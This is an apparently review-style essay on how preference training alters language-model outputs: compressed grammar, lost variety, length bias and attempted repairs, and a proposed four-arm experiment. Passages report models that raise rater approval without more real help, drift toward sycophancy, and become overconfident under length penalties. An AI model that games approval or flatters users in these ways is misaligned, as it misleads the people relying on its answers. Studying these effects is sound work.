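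For a second comparison, which doesn't depend on human writers, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back to get roughly the same content in different wording. Most of the features became rarer, so the models could have used plainer wording. But translation software tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones whoever wrote them, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the drop would occur with any text. Results from the smaller models provide a partial check on this. Translation hardly changed the rates of rare word combinations for the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3, but it lowered them as much for Olmo 3 Think as for the commercial models.

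The study found that models often use constructions that slowed people down in earlier experiments. It did not test whether people understand these particular texts less well, which would require measuring readers' reading times or asking them comprehension questions. Some of the features may also have benefits. For example, a verb that attributes intentions to a song can be harder to process but also make a sentence livelier.

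Preference training is an unlikely culprit here. Clark and colleagues suspect a pressure to say more in fewer tokens, which they attribute to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, since human feedback has tended to reward longer ones. To see whether such a pressure could change grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences. A program checked each sentence, and the reward fell by $\lambda$ for every token used. At the optimum, the odds of the shorter of two correct wordings are

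$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{long})}\; e^{\lambda \Delta/\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. This is the same formula that multiplied a stock phrase, with brevity in place of raters' taste. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.04$, saving one token multiplies the odds by 12.

Every model trained with a length penalty but no KL penalty ended up omitting "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. People vary more, and tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. The omission spread to similar phrases such as "sure (that)", but to only one of four unrelated constructions. These results make the explanation plausible but don't show that it holds for commercial models, whose training the researchers couldn't inspect. If it does hold, human raters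 may have helped keep model prose readable. The difficulty also isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on these features.

### Loss of variety

If someone asks an assistant to pick a day of the week at random and it answers "Wednesday", no rater could fault the answer. If it answers "Wednesday" to everyone, it isn't choosing at random, but only someone who sees many of its answers can tell. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that where a model should have chosen each option equally often, it gave the same one in more than 94% of calls.

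Comparisons of two answers can't reveal this, for a simple mathematical reason. If $w(y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ beats a fixed competitor, a model's win rate is

$$W(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, w(y)$$

A model's win rate is an average over its answers, so it doesn't depend on how many different answers the model gives. Suppose each of ten jokes beats the competitor 60% of the time. A model that tells all ten equally often wins 60% of its comparisons, and so does a model that tells only the first. If the first joke is slightly better than the others, the model that tells only that one wins more. In RLHF, only the KL penalty counteracts this concentration on one answer. Even a rater who sees the same joke twice in one comparison can only record a tie.

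In 2024 Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, as Karouzos and colleagues recount. Karouzos and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 on prompts for short stories. Both the Think and the Instruct models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, but the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Think's stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, so measuring variety by counting different phrases would have shown an increase.

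Losing variety can be an improvement, because a base model's answers vary partly through the many kinds of mistake it makes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they looked only at correct answers. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

### Why raters might favour the typical answer

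Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the preference data. They argue that people favour text that seems familiar, and they add this taste to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The first term is how useful the answer really is. The second is larger for answers that the base model finds likely, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for the typical. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

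$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, training raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, so the likely ones become even more likely. If the base model tells one joke twice as often as another equally good one, a power of 2 makes the ratio 4 to 1, and a power of 5 makes it 32 to 1.

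One test of whether people prefer typical text used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. However, equally correct answers can differ in other ways. The more typical answers may also have been clearer, in which case raters were rewarding good writing.

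The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two jokes of 20 tokens, their estimate of 0.57 therefore has to be divided by 20. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gives a power of about 1.3, which turns a ratio of 2 to 1 into 2.4 to 1. Without the division, the power would be 6.7 and the ratio about 100 to 1. The argument gives a plausible direction for the effect, but repeated telling of a single joke needs either much heavier training or some other cause.

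The trained model can still produce much of the variety. When asked five times for a joke about coffee, the model in *Verbalized Sampling* told the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it told five different ones. The table shows how much the responses varied in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over several commercial and open models.

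| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five at once, with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for several answers at once, especially for jokes. Human raters also found pairs of outputs from the last kind of request the most different. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found that asking for probabilities added little or nothing. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o gave 90% of those answers in 50 attempts when asked for all of them, and 84% when also asked for probabilities.

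For someone who asks for several jokes, then, the loss is partly avoidable. Most people ask for one.

### Whether different models give the same answers

If models also resemble each other, switching models won't give a reader much more variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same slogan for a self-help page, word for word. The 25 models' metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time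 is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests set too low a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. This suggests some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests does.

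The evidence did not support two groups of metaphors either. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river metaphor, and the weaver came fourth with 13.6%. In answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. One metaphor dominated and many others were rare, which does not show that the models are original. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

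Neither project established how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand human volunteers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models and discarded them. Both projects also studied finished assistants, so their results can't show how much of the sameness comes from preference training.

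Whether the loss of variety is a side effect depends on the reader. Someone who wants a single good story is better off with the trained Olmo model, but people who ask for several stories, or who read what thousands of others have generated, are worse off. They cannot report the lost variety by choosing between two answers.

### Style as part of what users get

Nathan Lambert, whose textbook chapter on style is published by Manning, thinks critics undervalue style. People buy new tellings of old stories, so presentation has value even when the information isn't new. He says it is accepted that Llama 3's assistants did so well on Chatbot Arena because their personality was more fun, and he calls a more enjoyable model "delivered value".

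Lambert's argument correctly rebuts the claim that a change of style is worthless by definition. A user who enjoys an assistant more has gained something, and if the developer intended that, it isn't a side effect. But the evidence that Llama 3 delivered value is that people voted for it, and the users in OpenAI's A/B test also liked the GPT-4o update. Votes cast after a single exchange can't show whether people will still enjoy a personality next month, or whether they will come to find it cloying or be encouraged by it in a bad decision. Lambert's view would have stronger support if people who had used the livelier model for weeks kept choosing it over a plainer one.

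### Poor writing or too much of it

Another defence of the models is that their prose is good and readers have just seen it too often. A phrase that works well the first time can be tiresome by the fiftieth. On this view, raters who reward the phrase are judging the individual answer correctly.

The evidence on exposure is mixed. Psychologists have long reported a mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they encounter often, and *Verbalized Sampling* cites it as a reason raters favour familiar text. People also seem to adopt some of the models' vocabulary. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts and found a moderate rise in AI-associated words after 2022, but it leaves the cause open. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) interprets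 similar changes in spontaneous speech as a sign that people internalize the models' word choices. People don't necessarily like the words they use, but those who were very tired of "delve" would presumably avoid saying it.

*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) reports that some writers avoid such words because readers now see them as signs that a machine wrote the text. This suggests a third explanation, that a reader may object to a phrase because of what it implies about the writer's effort, even if the phrase is apt and the reader hasn't seen it for weeks.

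An experiment could separate three reasons readers might dislike a stylistic habit: it is poor writing, they have seen it too often, or they associate it with models. Researchers would write pairs of passages that differ only in the habit, preferably one that models rarely use, since few readers are still new to the common ones. Half the participants would first read several dozen texts full of the habit, and the other half would read the same texts without it. Everyone would then rate both versions of some new passages and answer questions about them. If the habit is poor writing, even the second group would prefer the version without it or understand that version better. If overexposure is the cause, only the first group would prefer the version without it. Telling some participants that a person wrote the passages and others that a model did would show how much the ratings depend on the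 supposed author.

In the blind reading of "rather than", uses from 2019 annoyed the two reviewers far less than recent ones did. If the reviewers had simply been tired of the phrase, both should have annoyed them about equally. Overexposure to the phrase therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, though this is only a little evidence.

A habit that readers disliked because they had seen it too often would still be a side effect, because those readers are an identifiable group who would rather be without it. But the reason for their dislike would affect what developers should do. Banning one overused phrase would help only until its replacement became just as common, so it would be more useful for models to vary their phrasing and to differ more from each other.

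## Whether the gain can be kept without the side effect

To find out whether the gain in helpfulness can be had without the unwanted habit, researchers have to compare ordinary preference training with the other available methods.

### Forced, avoidable and absent trade-offs

Suppose researchers measure two things for each available method $m$: the gain $G(m)$, such as how often readers prefer the trained model's answers, and the size of the side effect $S(m)$. The frontier is the largest gain that any method achieves at each level of the side effect:

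$$F(s) = \max\{\, G(m) : S(m) \le s \,\}$$

Where $F$ rises with $s$, a larger gain requires accepting a larger side effect. A method lies inside the frontier if another method does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

The invented numbers below show three possibilities. In each cell, the first figure is how often readers prefer the model's answers to the SFT model's, and the second is how many answers end with needless advice.

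| Training | Forced | Avoidable | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50%, 0% | 50%, 0% | 50%, 0% |
| Ordinary, light | 58%, 10% | 58%, 10% | 58%, 0% |
| Ordinary, heavy | 66%, 30% | 66%, 30% | 66%, 0% |
| Repaired | 60%, 15% | 66%, 5% | 66%, 0% |

When the trade-off is forced, every increase in gain brings more advice, whichever method the developer picks. When it is avoidable, the repaired run does better than both ordinary runs, so ordinary training falls short of the best available trade-off. The remaining 5% may be unavoidable, or a better repair may remove it. In the last column, heavier training raises the gain without producing the advice. Tülu 3 provides a real example, since DPO left its use of "rather than" about as common as before.

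The ordinary runs are identical in the first two columns. A developer who varies only the strength of ordinary training will see the gain and the side effect rise together whether the trade-off is avoidable or forced, and can't tell which it is without trying another method. One method that removes the side effect and keeps the gain is enough to show that the trade-off is avoidable. It is harder to show that a trade-off is forced, because the right method may not exist yet.

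Attempts to repair the side effects include altering the training pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues), correcting the reward (Shapira and colleagues), removing the goblin reward (OpenAI) and removing an internal direction (Anand and colleagues). But most published attempts concern length, which is easy to count.

### Removing the preference for length

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO lengthens answers far more than its training data would suggest. In Anthropic's comparisons of conversational replies, the chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. After ordinary DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

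Their remedy subtracts $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this new reward adds one term to the formula, where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths of the two answers:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|A| - |B|\big)\right)$$

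Suppose raters chose A, which is 20 tokens longer than B, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Before training, the formula already gives A a 55% chance of being chosen instead of 50%. Length explains part of the choice, so training on this pair changes the model less. If A were 20 tokens shorter than B, the formula would give it a 45% chance, and the update would be larger.

GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen answers in the data. At a given $\beta$, the length penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing how often they won. Raising $\beta$ can also keep answers short, so Park and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal average length. Models with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty won nearly 20% more often on conversation, and nearly 15% more often on summaries, than models with a large $\beta$ and no penalty. GPT-4's bias toward long answers can't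 explain this difference, so ordinary DPO was not reaching the highest win rate possible for the length of its answers.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model instead. The reward model gives two scores, one for quality and one for length, and is trained so that their sum predicts the raters' choices. Training also pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. The language model is then trained on the quality score alone. On held-out comparisons, the method reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while the reward model's accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

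Researchers tested the two-score method by training many versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna with different settings. They plotted GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness against average answer length to directly estimate the best helpfulness achievable at each length. At 210 tokens or more, the two-score method did better than the ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs included a length penalty. Eight college students compared answers at three matched lengths and preferred the new method's answers at each. Scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed. In the same year, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reported better performance with answers 10–40% shorter.

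Some recent results are stronger. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 77.2 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests, and its answers averaged 1,171 tokens. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average length to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the reward to discourage needless length raised the score to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. This gain was at least comparable to that of ordinary GRPO. During training with this version, answers first grew longer and then shrank.

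Other methods remove only part of the length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length, the lowest of any method it compared, with no loss on benchmarks after PPO.

Removing the preference for length can also remove a preference for useful detail. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues tested length-balanced data and two-score reward models in 2025. Both methods reduced the correlation with length but made predictions of raters' choices less accurate overall. On prompts where raters favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

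Most of the added length therefore seems unnecessary for winning approval, at least when a language model is the judge. But an approval score and a token count can't show whether the model developed some other side effect instead.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can push a model towards another, an effect they call *reward bias substitution*. To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct further with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated the training with four random seeds at each of three values of $\lambda$.

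They then asked each model 1,000 open trivia questions and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. In the table, calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

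| | Before GRPO | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

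The strongest length penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens and lowered accuracy on open questions by 15 percentage points. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so the model had not become less capable in general. Without the penalty, neither accuracy nor calibration got worse, so ordinary training with this reward model was not the cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

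Overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, with accuracy falling 15 points and confidence rising 4.

The penalty also shortened answers by more than training had lengthened them. Training without the penalty added only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204. At $\lambda = 4$, answers were slightly shorter than before training, and the drop in accuracy to 52% was within the margin of error (47% to 57%). Clear damage appeared at $\lambda = 8$, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than the original model's.

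A simplified version of the mathematics suggests why the difference matters. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, including $a$ points per token, and the features of the starting model's answers follow a joint normal distribution. Removing the length term changes the average of any other feature $\phi_j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{a}{\beta}\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\text{length},\, \phi_j)$$

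For example, let $a$ be 0.002 and $\beta$ be 0.1. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, hedges per answer have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.4, so their covariance is 20. Removing the length term makes the average answer 50 tokens shorter and removes an average of 0.4 hedges per answer. The preference for length had added those hedges, so removing the term only restores the level that training would have produced without that preference. A larger penalty removes more hedges, including ones that warned readers about real uncertainty.

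The experiment is also too small to support a general rule. It covers one 3-billion-parameter model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave the trained models' answers higher scores when they were more confident. They also did not count refusals, which could have lowered accuracy, though they consider this unlikely. They did not measure approval, so the experiment can't show how much of the usual gain remained under the penalty.

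In one related case, Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' win rates still declined late in training, and the models became too quick to refuse. Miao and colleagues did not compare these refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

Other methods have shortened answers without this kind of damage. In *ODIN*, models trained on the quality score wrote slightly longer answers than the starting model and scored about two points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A length penalty can harm accuracy, particularly a strong one, but there is little evidence that every reduction in length does.

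### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the harm

Researchers often test a repaired reward model by scoring a fixed collection of answers and checking whether the scores still follow length. But training changes which answers the language model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection can always tell a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

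The proof uses one reward model, one repair, one test collection and four starting models. Each answer has three features, which could be length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters, but the reward model adds up all three, and the repair removes length from the sum. The features are unrelated in the test collection, but in the starting models' answers length is correlated with the others in four different ways. With $a = \beta = 1$, the covariance formula gives these outcomes:

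| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, with another feature changed |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test gives the same result in all four cases because they differ only in the starting model, which the test doesn't involve. The reward model, the repair and the test collection are the same. The proof counts any change in confidence as "substitution", including a fall that some users might welcome.

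A second proof shows that it would be enough for researchers to compare answers from models trained with and without the repair, measuring both true quality and every other feature they suspect training affects.

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the adjustment cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But picking the best answer only involves comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five adjusted reward models now favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate. The effects on win rates were small and went in both directions.

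The quality score in *ODIN* had almost no overall correlation with answer length, but the paper's accuracy figures imply that the longer answer scored higher in about 73% of test pairs, while raters preferred it in 66%.

Some reward models penalize long answers instead of favoring them. *One Bias After Another* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found recent models with a penalty so strong that they less often prefer a long, correct mathematical solution to a short, wrong one, probably because their developers had balanced the training data for length. The paper's method removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. In the re-test, this improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the paper and the re-test, so they were partly testing their own method.

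Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove a bias from preference training, and none reported enough evidence to establish that it had worked. In five, performance fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only in the re-test. Twelve reported that the trained model had improved but didn't track a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the trained model's true performance. None checked how confident the trained model's answers were.

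The repairs may have worked even though this hasn't been proven. Proof is difficult because nobody can list every feature that might change, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a method could pass and still have shifted the problem to a feature that wasn't checked. But researchers could easily check more features than they do. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) observes that earlier methods generally address a single bias, which researchers have to identify first.

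A length penalty might encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO experiment, though, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in when challenged.

### Style features move together under instructions

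Style features can be hard to separate even without further training. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave eight finished models instructions such as "Please be friendly in your response", covering 13 styles common in research on conversational agents. They used a language model to judge which of two answers of similar length, one written with the instruction and one without, was friendlier, more professional, and so on.

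On average, an instruction moved the win rate for a style it didn't mention by 16.6 points away from 50%. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made six of the eight models seem less professional. Some effects were lopsided. Asking for helpfulness made answers more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing style made them less helpful.

Cho and colleagues then tried to undo the most striking conflict for each model in each of two kinds of conversation. The table shows the average percentage-point change in win rate for the style they had asked for and the style they were trying to correct.

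| Repair | Requested style | Corrected style |
|---|---|---|
| A fuller instruction ("be friendly but professional") | −13.5 | +28.5 |
| Adding a style direction to the model's activations | −21.9 | +19.2 |
| DPO | −26.9 | +29.8 |
| SFT | −22.1 | +26.6 |

Every repair weakened the requested style on average, but the study's design may make the trade-off look more severe than it is. The researchers picked the pairs with the strongest conflicts. Some of those conflicts are partly a matter of definition, since a word like "wonderful" can make an answer both friendlier and less formal. For DPO, the chosen answers came from the fuller instruction and the rejected ones from the simple request to be friendly, so training directly discouraged answers that were only friendly.

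One exception was a Gemma model that became less efficient when asked to sound like an expert. Training it with DPO to restore its efficiency also raised its win rate for expertise from 60% to 71%.

The experiment is good evidence that developers can't adjust each style feature independently. It is much weaker evidence about whether helpfulness requires any particular style, because most of the requested styles were qualities such as friendliness and curiosity, and nobody measured whether users accomplished more.

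### Expert writers as raters

The repairs for length try to remove something from the preferences that raters expressed. Developers could also collect preferences from different people.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, started from 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and experts had edited. They treated each edited paragraph as better than the original and trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. They tested the models on 4,729 judgments of writing quality, most of them by experts. Their best reward model was right 74% of the time, while general models such as GPT-4o did little better than chance. In one example, a language model chose its own paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature.

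Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the experts' edits. They had it revise drafts in several ways and kept the revision that the reward model scored highest. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for the two texts being compared differed by more than a point.

The reward model only selected from finished revisions, which is much milder optimization than RLHF. Heavier training might exploit the reward model's mistakes, as happened with the early reward models for summaries. Still, the result suggests that learning from comparisons doesn't have to produce the stock style, because comparisons from skilled editors can favour better prose.

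Good prose is a large part of what a user wants from a short story, so improving the style makes the model more helpful. The tests covered fiction, non-fiction and marketing. A programmer who wants working code may care about different things, and training a model on expert writers' preferences might not make it more helpful to that programmer.

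## What evidence would establish or refute the trade-off

Researchers have tested the five parts of the claim separately, on different models and with different measures of helpfulness. A repair that shortens one model's answers without lowering GPT-4's ratings of them doesn't show whether another model's users would accomplish as much with shorter answers. A single experiment could test all five parts if its designers decide beforehand what would count as a positive or negative result.

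### What would support or count against each part

| Part | Supports it | Counts against it | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | People finish more tasks with the preference-trained model than with the SFT model it started from | Their success rates differ by less than a margin chosen beforehand | Raters prefer the trained model to the base model |
| Change | A habit is more common after assistant training than before it, on the same prompts | Its frequency stays within a chosen margin | The finished model writes differently from people |
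| Cause | Copies of one SFT model acquire the habit with preference training but not without it | The habit is equally common with and without preference training | A finished assistant has the habit and its base model doesn't |
| Unwanted | An identified group of readers, blind to the source, chooses whole texts without the habit | They choose both versions about equally often, or prefer the habit | A detector flags the text |
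| Tied | No available method keeps the gain without the habit | One method does | Gain and habit rise together as ordinary training gets heavier |

The findings in the last column are common because they are easy to produce. Boggia, for instance, concedes that comparing human text with text from finished models can't show where the overuse of self-correction comes from.

Whether the gain and the habit appear tied can also depend on the training stage at which researchers measure them. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, found that ordinary DPO beat a version with a length correction, particularly on mathematics and programming. Ettinger and colleagues also lost some benchmark performance when they controlled length during DPO. But their length-controlled model was the better one after the final stage of reinforcement learning, so measurements that ended with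 DPO would have shown a trade-off that the finished model didn't have.

### Four versions of the same training

The experiment starts from one SFT checkpoint and trains copies of it in different ways, called arms.

1. *No preference training*: the copy stays as it is.
2. *Ordinary pairs*: the comparisons keep whatever style differences they came with.
3. *Matched pairs*: both answers in each pair have the same style.
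4. *Randomized pairs*: a coin toss decides which answer in each pair gets the lists, the extra length or the closing advice.

For the question about South Africa's president, the ordinary pair contains a long, correct answer with a caution and a short, wrong answer. The matched pair might be "Cyril Ramaphosa" and "Jacob Zuma". In the randomized arm, the caution appears in the wrong answer half the time, so it no longer predicts which answer was preferred. If the habit appears only in the ordinary arm, the link between style and choice in the data caused it. If it appears in all three trained arms, something else about the training caused it, such as exposure to new text.

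*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that even if the pairs that differ only in style are deleted, the remaining pairs still push the model toward the chosen answers' style. It instead reverses the style-only pairs and gives each the weight $w = p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is factually wrong. If $p$ is 20%, $w$ is 0.25. In every hundred pairs, the 80 reversed ones then push against the style with a total weight of 20, which cancels the push from the other 20. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if every pair has the same style difference. Randomizing each pair avoids the second assumption.

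The arms should also have equally good answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answers drives most of DPO's gain, while Ettinger and colleagues found that a strong contrast within each pair was critical. A careless rewrite could change either. The researchers should therefore rewrite the ordinary pairs too, first into another style and then back, so that incidental corrections appear in every arm. Reber and colleagues did this with single answers.

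Each trained arm needs several values of $\beta$, to trace how gain and habit change together, and several random seeds. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) tested something close to the randomized arm by balancing the length preferences in its training pairs. In the original pairs, 164 descriptions were rejected for being too short and only 60 for being too long, so the pairs tended to favour length. When the two numbers were made equal, the share of descriptions that met the combined requirements rose by 6.5 percentage points on one set of images and 8.0 on another. The result is encouraging, but each condition had only one DPO run and the balance of vocabulary changed at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to balancing length.

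With three trained arms, four values of $\beta$ and four seeds, the experiment needs 48 training runs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on at least two starting models from different families, and using two would double the number of runs.

### Measuring the gain and the habit

The researchers should measure helpfulness in two ways. First, they assign people at random to one of the trained models and give them tasks with a checkable outcome, such as fixing a program or finding the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The models answer in their own style, since a clear layout may be part of what helps. Second, the researchers rewrite answers from every model into one style, and other people choose between them without knowing which model wrote which.

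If users accomplish more with the ordinary arm but raters do not prefer its rewritten answers, the style itself probably helped users. If raters prefer its original answers but not its rewritten ones, and users accomplish no more with it, training has mainly raised approval.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared a DPO model with the SFT model it was trained from, on a small scale. Assessors preferred the DPO model in 28.0% of judgments and the SFT model in fewer. Many judgments were ties or cases in which both models failed. With about 450 judgments, the difference was inconclusive.

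For style, researchers should count features in the trained models' own answers to new prompts. A model's ability to rank existing answers is a poor substitute. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations. On 600 unseen lists, it put the right response first 99.5% of the time, yet almost everything it wrote was one meaningless string, repeated. Ordinary DPO did not cause this collapse in their tests. But across 17 training runs on a general preference dataset, the models that ranked unseen answers better tended to write answers that two public reward models scored lower.

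The experiment should measure some features that nobody tried to change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy. The experiment could also measure the use of lists, bold text, stock words, closing advice and the phrase "rather than", as well as how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

Readers then judge several whole texts in a row from the same model, because some habits become tiresome only with repetition. To check whether overexposure affects their judgments, one group should be people who read assistants' prose every day and another should be people who have read hardly any.

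### Decision rules

Let $U$ be the share of tasks that users complete and $S$ the frequency of the unwanted habit. An arm passes if

$$U_{\text{arm}} - U_{\text{ordinary}} > -m \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{\text{arm}} - S_{\text{SFT}} < s$$

Here $U_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the success rate at the best value of $\beta$ for ordinary pairs. The researchers choose the margins $m$ and $s$ before training. The confidence intervals, not just the averages, must satisfy both conditions.

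- If ordinary training doesn't improve users' success, or doesn't produce a habit that either group of readers minds, there is no trade-off to test.
- If some arm passes at some $\beta$, and passes again with new training runs and new participants, the trade-off is refuted for that habit.
- If the intervals show that every arm fails at every $\beta$, the experiment supports the trade-off.
- If the intervals are too wide to show either, the result is inconclusive.

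Suppose users complete 50% of tasks with the SFT model and 60% with the ordinary arm, while the share of answers that close with advice rises from 2% to 30%. The randomized arm passes if the data rule out a success rate more than 2 points below the ordinary arm's and an advice rate more than 3 points above the SFT model's. If its success rate is 59.5%, with an interval for the difference from −1.8 to +0.8, and its advice rate rises by at most 2 points, it passes. If the interval ran from −4 to +3, the result would be inconclusive because the loss could exceed 2 points.

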